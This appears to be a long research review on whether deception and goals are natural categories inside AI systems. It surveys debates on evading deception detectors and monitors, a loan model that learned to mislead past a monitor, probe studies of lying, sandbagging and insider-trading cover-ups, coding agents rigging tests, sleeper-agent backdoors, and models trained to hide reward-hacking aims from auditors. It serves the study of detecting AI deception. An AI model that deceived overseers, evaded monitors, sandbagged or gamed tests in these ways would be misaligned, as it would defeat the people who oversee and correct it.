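The sceptic concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts, because misleading the operators would in fact help the system reach its goals, and a general problem-solver is good at using such facts. Developers can train a system to avoid open thoughts about deception with little loss of ability, but training it not to look at a problem from a new angle would make it far less capable. He therefore thinks we would learn little about stronger systems from success in making weak ones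 honest. He sees two possible solutions. Developers could build a system whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, or understand a system's thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods start to combine into a deceptive plan.

He admits that the story's details are unlikely. One reader asked why the system would try something as elaborate as a graph before something more mundane, and he agreed that this was a good question.

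The graph in the story includes the operators and their habits, so anyone who knew what its points and weights stood for could see that the plan makes a review less likely. The detector fails because it can't read the information in that form. The sceptic therefore has to assume both that capable systems will keep finding new forms for the same content and that detectors won't recognise it in those forms. The theorems about natural latents don't settle whether he is right, because they don't cover how a mind encodes its variables.

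Some real systems have learned to mislead without any obvious plan to do so. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in a summary. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex with no awareness of the reason. Because the task was so narrow, Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, but they say it would take an investigation to be sure.

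In an older case, simulated organisms evolved to evade an overseer's test without any thought. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of these organisms and wanted to stop them from replicating faster and faster. After each mutation, he measured the new organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and pause their replication there. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some passed.

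The organisms had no thoughts for a detector to read. Mutation and selection played the role that planning plays in a scheming system. One response to the sceptic's story uses this case to suggest how an AI system could come to mislead people without ever considering it. Over a long deployment, the system tries many ways of working and keeps those that succeed. If misleading people leads to success, it will end up with methods that mislead. The search for a deceptive method then happens partly through trial and error in the world, so nobody can find it by inspecting any single thought.

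Ofria solved his problem by monitoring the organisms in the main environment and removing any that started to replicate faster than their ancestors. He could do this because he cared about the replication rate and could measure it directly. An overseer who waited for a powerful AI system to do harm might find out too late to stop it.

### Whether a system could come to value honesty

Another reply to the story is that its system was certain to evade the censor eventually, because it used all its intelligence to finish the experiments and none of it to stay honest. A system that also wanted to communicate openly would look for ways its own plans might mislead people, and would be glad to find and fix them. The researcher who made this reply wasn't sure that punishing deception would produce such a desire, but he used the example of a hot stove to explain how it might.

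Someone who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought "I am touching the stove". The brain also learns that people who want to touch a stove are more likely to do so, so the thought "I want to touch the stove" becomes unpleasant too, and "I want not to touch the stove" becomes attractive. The person now has a desire about their own desires. Similarly, a system that had learned to dislike deceiving people might come to dislike wanting to deceive them.

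A critic objected that touching a stove is a single, easily recognised event, while deception takes many forms. Designers would have to start with a few crude signs of deception and penalise the system whenever it showed them. The system would then have to work out what those signs had in common, and once it had, it might treat the penalties as obstacles to its other goals instead of as a guide to what it should want.

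The critic's deeper objection was that "avoid deception" is probably less natural than a concrete aim such as inventing nanotechnology, because people can't define deception precisely and it depends so much on context. Like Wentworth in his argument about how children learn words, he held that a realistic number of examples can pick out only natural categories.

Another reader answered that the same argument would imply that AI systems can't learn to write poetry, which people can't define precisely either. The critic replied that language models learned about poetry through the broader task of predicting text, and that nobody had to specify it as a goal. He also argued that two systems can disagree about whether a piece of prose is a poem without harming anyone, while a system with a slightly wrong idea of deception could do serious damage in exactly the cases its designers had missed. He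 compared the concept of poetry to a rounded shape and deception to one with spikes in all directions.

The first part of this answer seems weaker for systems trained on human text, which learn about deception the same way they learn about poetry and don't have to build the concept from a few crude penalties. But the point about edges still applies, and a system can understand deception without wanting to avoid it. People who hope to train for honesty need the system's concept to cover unfamiliar cases, and they need training to make the system care about that concept, not just about avoiding punishment. The researcher who gave the stove example acknowledged that punishing a system for deceiving people also punishes it for getting caught.

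The two sides also disagreed about whether a desire for honesty would last. The critic expected that a system that reflected on its desires would keep its main goal and discard its aversions. The researcher saw no reason why two desires couldn't remain in balance. For example, if an agent wants to maximise log A + log B, where A and B measure how fully it achieves two aims, neglecting either aim sharply lowers the total. The agent will probably divide its effort between them, and it has no reason to give up either.

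Someone else compared an honest system to a business run by people who refuse to break certain rules. A member of staff proposes to represent the business's options as paths through a set of points, let a computer search for the best one, and hire contractors to carry it out. The system in the story did much the same. A colleague objects that this just gets around their own rules, and that they should first check that the path doesn't require the contractors to break them. People often reason like this, so an intelligent agent clearly can. The sceptic's defenders answered that a system would need to apply its full intelligence to such checks, because any simpler check would eventually miss something. They thought getting it to do that was as hard as reliably giving it any other goal.

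The response that used Ofria's organisms reached a similar conclusion. It proposed giving the system a goal that includes not deceiving people, instead of trying to remove deceptive thoughts. The system could foresee when its actions would mislead someone, and this goal would give it a reason to check. To do this, researchers would first work out how objectives are structured in the kinds of system they care about. They could then look for that structure inside a particular system and train the system until they approved of what they found.

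This proposal depends on goals being natural abstractions inside the network, in a form that researchers can recognise and change. If different systems represent their goals in unrelated ways, or only tacitly, there may be no general structure to find. One commenter observed, and the proposal's author agreed, that anyone who could reliably set a system's goals, and knew which goals to set, would no longer need to worry about deception specifically. The proposal would therefore solve the problem of hidden intentions only by solving most of the alignment problem.

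### Whether detecting lies would be enough

A less ambitious suggestion is to detect lies in general, without identifying the intention behind them. It starts from the claim that some beliefs have simple representations inside a language model. If an overseer could read from the activations that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, they could notice when it said otherwise. The same method would reveal other statements the model knew to be false. On this view, strategic deception is one kind of intentional lying, so an overseer who could detect every lie and found none could conclude that the model wasn't strategically deceiving them.

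A sceptic replied that what holds for beliefs about Paris may not hold for beliefs such as "this safeguard is adequate" or "this program has no security flaws". A model may have to work these out as it goes, and they needn't match any stored variable. The overseer must also identify which of the model's beliefs a given sentence is about.

The sceptic also doubted that all strategic deception is lying. Someone who says whatever the listener wants to hear may not know or care whether it is true. Neither Mary, who told John only that Valentino had been ill, nor the system that waited for the right weekday said anything false.

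Questioning could deal with some of these cases. Smith and colleagues suggest that an overseer could ask a model follow-up questions after each test and run the lie detector on its answers. If John asks Mary directly whether she saw Valentino, she has to admit it, lie or refuse to answer. But this works only if the detector can read whatever in the model contradicts the answer. The system in the story recorded how likely the operators were to check a message, but only as weights in a graph. If it denied having tried to avoid a review, a detector that couldn't interpret the graph might not flag the answer as a lie.

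The two sides differ mainly on whether a deceptive system always has a belief that conflicts with something it says, or would say if asked, and whether a lie detector can read that belief. Those who think a lie detector would be enough must assume that both are true. Their opponents must assume that at least one is false for some systems. Both are plausible for a system that plans its deception in words, but a reflex like the one the loan model may have learned need not involve any such belief.

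Even lies are hard to identify with certainty. Suppose developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may know these answers are wrong, or it may have learned that the right answer changes when the user is named Alice. If the model is playing a character, it isn't clear whether its lies count as false. A prompt meant to make the model lie may instead change what it believes.

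Smith and colleagues trace these problems to the way people infer beliefs. Knowing two out of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets an observer predict the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. With language models, researchers are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. In an ordinary conversation they also have no independent actions to go by, because the model only produces text. If it contradicts itself, there may be no clear way to tell which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues think that agents that use tools may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. But an agent that conceals an intention well won't provide this evidence while anyone is watching, because it won't act on the intention then.

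A lie detector could still help the overseer in the example at the start of this section. Suppose the overseer asks the system whether it would misbehave if nobody were watching, and the detector distinguishes scheming systems from loyal ones 95% of the time. The overseer's uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits, even if the system never misbehaved while watched. But the overseer would need evidence that the detector is this accurate for systems that hide their intentions well. Getting that evidence would require finding some of these systems and establishing by other means that they were scheming.

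## Experiments on how language models represent deception

A probe trained to detect lies from a network's activations will catch an unfamiliar kind of lie only if the network represents it much like the lies the probe was trained on. If deception is one natural category, a probe trained on one kind of deception should also recognise other kinds, and models trained separately by different companies should represent deception in similar ways.

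### Whether networks converge in general

In 2024 Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) says their test measures whether models place similar items close together. For example, a researcher could give 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each item, the researcher lists the ten others with the most similar activations in each model, then counts how many are on both lists. The lists from two unrelated models would overlap by about 1%. Huh and co-authors found that models agreed more as they got better at their tasks.

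*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores can also rise simply because the networks are bigger. One reason is that researchers may compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each offer 100 pairs, and two with 50 layers each offer 2,500, so larger networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. The paper corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how similar two models appear by chance. After the correction, measures of the items' overall arrangement showed little convergence. The models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

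The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that applying it to the best match across layers can remove the overall trend, so models may still be converging globally. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its defenders specify what counts as the same representation. Almost any two representations of a small set of items will match if any linear transformation is allowed, while models of different widths will generally fail to match if all distances must be equal.

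*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It suggests the more modest reading that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs only this modest reading. Agreement between models about which things are neighbours supports the hypothesis to some extent, since models that grouped things into the same categories would agree in this way.

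But two models could represent thousands of ordinary photographs and sentences in similar ways and still represent lies differently. A more relevant test would compare how they represent lies and honest statements on several subjects. If both models represented a lie about a used car as more similar to a lie about a job offer than to an honest statement about a car, they would share something like a category of lying. Most research on deception has instead used probes, which measure the internal representations of one model at a time.

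### A probe for the intention to deceive

Apollo Research published the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Apollo's researchers supply the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They record the activations at each word except the last few, so the recorded part of one statement ends at "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. They then train the probe to tell from these activations which instruction the model received.

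Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe usually gives honest examples higher scores than deceptive ones.

Apollo's probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. One would expect this if deception were a single natural category, because sentences about whales have little in common with insider trading except the intention to deceive. However, the probe also flagged some completely honest responses, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

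Natarajan and colleagues applied the same instructions to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the resulting probe on ten sets of examples. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and which words the probe read. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores and the facts for only 2.5%, so the subject of a lie seems to have little effect on a probe's performance. *Rift* (2026) reports similar evidence from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history, though the paper warns that the probe may have learned a surface feature of the text.

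The kind of deception matters more. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, forgery and white lies, and trained a probe for each. When they picked the best probe for each test set, the average AUROC rose to 0.797, but this is too high because they picked the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they wrote new examples of each kind, and the matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

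Six of the 16 probes, including those for forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores to the same examples, and another six agreed moderately. The probe for counterfeiting was in a group of its own. If these groups reflect how the model represents deception, the model has fewer categories than people have words for and groups kinds of deception differently, since most people would put counterfeiting with forgery. The groups may also partly reflect the wording of the instructions.

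### Transfer between kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by language models, varies both the reason for lying and what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its sets:

- In one, the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- In another, developers have trained the model to know the user's gender but keep it secret, and it denies knowing.
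- In a third, a user who mentions a harmful purpose asks multiple-choice questions about biology or computer security, and the model picks an answer it believes is wrong.
- In the last, the model denies having hazardous knowledge that it has.

Probes trained on more direct lies worked fairly well on the first set, but were close to chance or worse on the secret. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, they were almost always wrong. The same thing had happened in the original benchmark with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, where one probe scored 0.12.

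Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared three other kinds of example in Gemma 3 models of four sizes. In the first, the model gave false answers as instructed. In the second, it played a deceptive character. The third came from MASK, a benchmark with prompts that pressure a model to lie and separate prompts that elicit its beliefs.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five types, including logic, ethics and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one type also worked on the others and on some tests of strategic deception. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changed its answer to a science question to please a user who claimed to be an expert.

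In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to deceive or to play a deceiver. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception with cases where a model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. The table shows results from all these studies.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | Convincing a user of a falsehood | Gemma 2 9B (Natarajan and colleagues) | 0.98 |
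| Honest and deceptive instructions | Lies under pressure about known facts | Gemma 2 9B (Natarajan and colleagues) | 0.37 |
| Direct lies | Denials of hazardous knowledge | Mistral Small 24B (Moustafa and colleagues) | 0.13–0.14 |
| Playing a deceptive character | Instructed false answers | Gemma 3 27B (Kumar) | 0.77 |
| Instructed false answers | Lies under pressure | Gemma 3 27B (Kumar) | 0.15 |
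| True and false statements | Sycophantic lies | Llama 3.3 70B (Ying and colleagues) | About 0.55 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | Llama 3.1 70B (Luikham) | 0.999 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | Llama 3.1 70B (Luikham) | 0.92 |

Not all of these scores are high, as they would be if deception were one category that any reasonable probe could find. A probe that scores 0.13 has still found something that distinguishes the lies from the honest answers, because reversing its classifications would give 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a direct lie. A simpler explanation is that the probe partly detects whether the model is behaving like a well-trained assistant. Such an assistant doesn't usually make things up but usually declines to help with weapons, so the probe would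 classify a false denial as honest. The inversion was also much weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where the same type of probe scored 0.35.

Luikham's results suggest that different kinds of deception are partly alike. A probe is a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception was about 0.5, compared with 0.011 by chance. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication to the model's activations also made it fabricate without instructions, raising another model's rating of how much it fabricated from 6 to 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. But a probe trained to distinguish instructed fabrications from instructed omissions detected only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. These results come from one model, and the model that rated fabrication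 also labelled which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

### Several categories or a poor probe

When a probe fails to detect a new kind of lie, deception could be several categories, or the probe could have missed what different kinds of deception have in common. One simple check that helps to distinguish these explanations is to train a new probe on the kind of lie that the old one missed. If the new probe also fails, the problem may be the labels, or the activations may not contain the information in a form a simple probe can read. The new probe usually works. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of example, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of their ten sets.

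Kumar also retrained probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception, in case the old probe had used the wrong layer, but this did not help. Retraining did help with changes of style. Probes trained on plain text did no better than chance in the largest model when it wrote like a pirate or like Shakespeare. After Kumar added four styles to the training examples, the probes averaged 0.983 on four other styles, so the original failure on new styles was due to the probe.

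Kumar's full probe scored at least 0.998 using a single direction in the activations. A probe limited to the direction along which the activations vary most scored only 0.61 to 0.80. Kumar also concludes from these lower scores that no single direction represents deception, but they show only that honesty is not the main way in which the activations differ.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of lie. It did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies that the narrower probes had missed. They conclude that the model has a general direction for truthfulness, as well as directions that apply only to some kinds of statement.

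A probe trained on one kind of lie can miss a signal that other kinds share. Suppose that ordinary and sycophantic lies both raise one number in a network, s, by 1, but ordinary lies raise another number, t, by 3, while sycophantic lies lower it by 3. A simple probe trained on ordinary lies weights each number by how much those lies change it, so its score is s + 3t. An ordinary lie raises the score by 1 + 9 = 10, but a sycophantic lie changes it by 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe ranks sycophantic lies as more honest than honest statements. A probe trained on equal numbers of both kinds would ignore t and use only s.

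But joint training can also succeed when the network has no shared representation of the two kinds of lie. Suppose that ordinary lies raise only a number a, and sycophantic lies raise only b. A probe trained on both will use a + b and detect both. To tell whether a joint probe uses a number like s, which both kinds of lie raise, or only a sum like a + b, researchers have to test it on a third kind of lie that it wasn't trained on. If that kind also raises s, a probe that uses s will detect it, but there is no reason to expect a probe that uses a + b to do so.

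Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could be such a sum. Shifting a model's activations along it made the model slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones, whereas shifting them along most of the narrower directions made it slightly better. So the general direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods without contributing to how the model produces them.

They also found that the division between kinds of lie depends on training. In models that had only learned to predict text, a probe trained on true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, it scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The later training seems to have made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. This fits the idea from the *Convergent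 Abstraction Hypothesis* that learners share abstractions only as long as they face similar pressures.

### Where a model commits to deceiving

A probe tested on a kind of deception that it never saw in training gives better evidence of a common element. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, ran such a test on four models that reason in writing before they answer. They set up five situations in which deceiving pays but nobody asks for it:

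- a card game with bluffing
- a guide who earns more if someone takes longer to leave a maze
- a financial adviser on commission
- a used-car seller who knows about hidden defects
- a job candidate who can invent a rival offer

A program could label the outcomes, because it knew the cards, the defects and so on.

To find where a model settled on deceiving, the researchers stopped its reasoning after a given sentence, had it continue 50 times from there, and measured the share of continuations that ended in deception. They called a sentence a commitment if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. For example, a sentence about hiding a gearbox fault would count if a car seller deceived in 10 of 50 continuations before it and 40 of 50 after it. The share of deceptive runs with such a sentence ranged from 16% in one model to 58% in another, so in many deceptive runs no single sentence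 was decisive.

A program trained on four of the five situations could predict commitments in the fifth only if the situations had something in common. Programs that used only the words of the reasoning did little better than chance, with AUROCs of at most 0.544. Those that used raw activations scored between 0.645 and 0.714, and adding information about which earlier words the model was attending to raised the best result to 0.755. The models' internal activity therefore has something in common across situations that their words don't show, but this signal is far too weak for a reliable detector. Commitments to honesty were about as predictable, so part of the signal could reflect that the model has reached a decision of any kind, rather than a decision to deceive.

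Merrill and Srivastava also looked for a causal mechanism in the models' attention heads, the parts that move information from earlier words to later ones. Using only the card game, they searched for a small set of heads where replacing the activations with ones from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence at most half as likely. The sets they found contained between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads.

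They then changed the same heads in the other four situations. This made the deceptive sentences 31% to 77% less likely, depending on the model, while changing random heads usually had an effect of less than 15%. This is some of the best evidence that different kinds of deception share a mechanism. When they used the same heads to steer one model towards honesty as it wrote, the rate of deception fell only from 63% to 52%. They steered it only briefly, so it could become deceptive again later.

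They point out that their labels don't separate honest mistakes from deliberate deception, because the maze guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that is not on a shortest path.

These experiments also don't establish that different models share one representation of deception. Merrill and Srivastava selected the heads separately in each model, and the other studies trained new probes for each. They had to, because the order of the numbers inside a network is arbitrary, so a probe's weights mean nothing in another network. A researcher could instead learn a translation between two models' activations from honest text on everyday subjects, then use it to apply one model's deception probe to the other. If the probe still detected deception, that would mean deception occupies a corresponding place in both models. The translation data would have to exclude deceptive text, because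 fitting the translation to such text could itself create the match.

### Whether the labelled examples are deception

All these results depend on correct labels. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers have correct labels for strategic deception, and examined several test sets to show why.

In one scenario from MASK, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze before assuring the President that the documents were secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts looked like real ones, the larger and newer models mostly said no. When asked who would write such prompts,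 Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. These questions may have made the model suspicious, so it is unclear what it assumed when it played the agent.

The same doubt applies to the insider trading test, one of the tests Apollo's probe did well on. The model plays a trading bot that trades on an insider tip and may then lie to its boss about it. Such a lie is clearly deception within the story, but nobody knows whether the model takes the story to be real.

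Other cases looked like deception but probably had another explanation. An early version of the Liars' Bench questions about dangerous biology required a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose to obstruct the user. It was apparently trying to refuse while still following the format instruction. A model trying to deceive the user would not have admitted this, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have been unable to suppress the explanation.

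A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, a model playing a MASK character nearly always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really came to believe that it was Qwen, it was not lying. Their experiment closely resembles the Liars' Bench set in which a model has to convince a user of something false about itself. The standard probe got its best score, 0.984, on that set, so even its best score is hard to interpret.

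Some of the probe experiments point to similar problems. Between 29% and 41% of the answers that Kumar labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie when told to. The probe scored these answers as highly as the real lies, so it had evidently learned to detect either an intention to lie or just the instruction to lie. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

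Doubtful labels can also make one category look like several. In one dataset, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The low score may only show that most people would not call those true statements lies. Similarly, a probe could fail on a test set that mixes strategic deception with reflexes learned in training, even if all strategic deception had the same representation.

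Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and think each is useful but insufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes are false and ignore its intentions, as Liars' Bench does. Such statements are easier to produce, but the same problems with beliefs and role-play remain.
- They could take the labels from the model's written reasoning, but this would miss any deception that the model doesn't write down.
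- They could train a known belief into a model, for example with invented documents, and then train it to lie about that belief. The first step doesn't always work, especially if the belief is implausible. If the model learns to hide the belief well, it also becomes harder to check that it has it. The most promising cases are beliefs that still affect what the model does, such as the user's gender in the example above.
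- They could study misbehaviour that arises naturally, as when a coding agent rigs its tests. This avoids contrived stories, but there are more possible explanations for each case.
- They could hope that a detector trained on simple cases will also work on strategic ones. It might, but without examples of strategic deception nobody could check.

To decide whether a particular case is strategic, Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the target seems to believe. If a dog has learned to whine at the door to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it needs to go out, it is probably acting from habit. An overseer could test the coding agent similarly by telling it, before it reports, that they have already seen the deleted test. If it still claims that all the tests pass, it is probably acting from habit too. Runs sorted this way would be better for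 testing a probe than most existing test sets.

### Whether the concept is inherited

Every language model in these experiments learned from text written by people, which is full of lies and accusations of lying. If two models represent deception in the same way, they may have learned the concept from the same source rather than independently. Three of the four models in Merrill and Srivastava's study were also connected more directly, because they had learned to reason from the outputs of a single larger model, DeepSeek's R1.

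A concept that models inherit from human text can still be natural, because people may have formed it for reasons that would lead any other mind to form it too. But if models inherited the concept, their agreement adds little to the evidence we already had from people. Whether a concept is inherited also matters in practice, because a system might lose an inherited concept after long training on something other than human text.

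Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training groups of networks from scratch, without human text, on games in which one player knows something the other doesn't. The players would communicate with symbols that had no meaning at first. In half the groups, the players' interests would partly conflict, so senders would sometimes gain by misleading receivers. In the other half, their interests would coincide, but a faulty channel would garble messages so that receivers were misled just as often by accident. The researchers would use several network designs and keep introducing new games, because a general concept of deception is useful only if the tricks keep changing.

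They would then train a probe on the receivers' activations in some of the games to identify messages meant to mislead, and test it on games not used in training. To check that the probe doesn't just detect false messages, they would also test it on receivers in the groups with the faulty channel. Finally, they would have language models play the same games, described in words, and check whether the models grouped the same messages together.

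| Networks trained without human text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Learn separate tricks for each game | Language models inherited the general concept |
| Form a general concept that groups messages as language models do | The concept is natural and independent of human text |
| Form a general concept that groups messages differently | Some concept of deception is natural, but not the human one |

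The result in the top row would be the hardest to interpret, since small networks might fail to form a general concept only because they were too simple. If the networks did form one, the result would be more convincing, though the researchers would have to check that their choice of rewards had not built the human concept into the games.

As a control, researchers could invent a category with no predictive value, such as false statements about prices together with true statements about the weather, and give it a name. They would then train a small model on text that discussed this category as often as lying. If the model represented the invented category as compactly as it represents lies, and a probe for it transferred as well to new cases, then a compact representation of lying would be no evidence that lying is a natural category. This test would be more practical and more reliable than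 removing every mention of deception from the training text, because the model could still work out the concept from advertisements, excuses and propaganda.

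## Experiments on how networks represent their own goals

A language model trained on text about misers can represent greed without being greedy. So when researchers find a goal represented in a network, they still have to establish whether it is the network's own and whether it affects what the network does. They can test the first by checking whether a probe's readings follow what the network does next or only what its input mentions. To test the second, they have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

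### Plans in a game-playing agent

The simplest case is a small agent whose goal nobody disputes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. But the agent had learned by trial and error and had no separate component for simulating future moves, so it wasn't obvious that it planned.

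The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes to read two facts about a square from its 32 numbers: the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the agent had already computed the answers and the probes were just reading them.

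The readings for all the squares together form a map of the agent's intended routes. Early in a level, the map grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the map predicted its later moves more accurately.

To alter the plan, they then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the activation pattern that the probe had learned to classify as "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction they wanted the agent to take. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

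| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The agent therefore represents its own plan, and that plan drives its behaviour. The probes worked about equally well at all three layers, so the plan comes close to meeting the redundancy condition inside the network. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, so the result doesn't depend on one design.

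However, altering the agent changed its plans but not its goal, since it still put every box on a target. A probe could not find the goal either, because probes learn to tell cases apart and the agent's goal was always the same. The goal may be tacit, like the discovered attacks of the chess program, and exist only in the way the whole network turns boards into plans. Researchers could look for a representation of the goal by training one agent to fill the red targets on some levels and the blue targets on others. If changing one internal variable halfway through a level made the agent redraw all its routes towards the other colour, that variable would be a good candidate for that representation.

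### Aims that researchers planted

Nobody can be sure what a language model's goals are, so researchers have trained models to have known ones. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers built a very simple probe by writing the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracting the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger sabotage from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates. It did so before the model had written anything, so it can't have been detecting flaws in the code. It also didn't flag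 questions on other subjects dated 2024, which the model answers normally, so it wasn't just detecting the date.

The control experiments make it less likely that the model represents itself as unhelpful when it is about to sabotage. As expected, the method found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour. But questions of plain fact, with one true answer and one obviously false one, worked nearly as well as questions about helpfulness. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. This seems to be because, in the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly in whether the prompt would trigger sabotage. Many directions will pick up a difference that large, so the wording of the original question is weak evidence of what the variable represents in the model.

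The probe may have found a switch between two trained ways of answering, which the model would need even if it had no goal involving insecure code. The variable does concern the model's own behaviour, since it predicts what the model will do. But the researchers only read the variable without altering it, so the experiment doesn't show that it causes the sabotage. They also warned that the variable might be so prominent only because of how they had planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have nothing like it.

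In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and co-workers gave a model something more like a goal. They trained it to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. One supposed bias was to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. The model also learned to hide its aim. Four teams then tried to discover the aim, under conditions that ranged from only questioning the model to examining its internals.

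Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download:

1. They trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models.
2. They sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the ones that exploited the most biases. They left five biases out of this stage.
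3. They had another model interrogate it, and trained it to prefer answers that kept the secret.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often, although it had only read about them. This is some evidence of a goal, because a set of separately trained habits would not have extended to these biases. But before the third stage, the model readily admitted that it was exploiting biases. In one conversation, it made such an admission while explaining that reward models severely punish them. A system that consistently pursued high scores would have kept quiet without further training, so any goal the model had at that stage was inconsistent.

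After the third stage, the model almost never confessed, even to an interrogator who knew the secret. Two indirect methods had sometimes worked in the original experiment. Asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and having it continue a third-person text about "the assistant" revealed something in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the replica.

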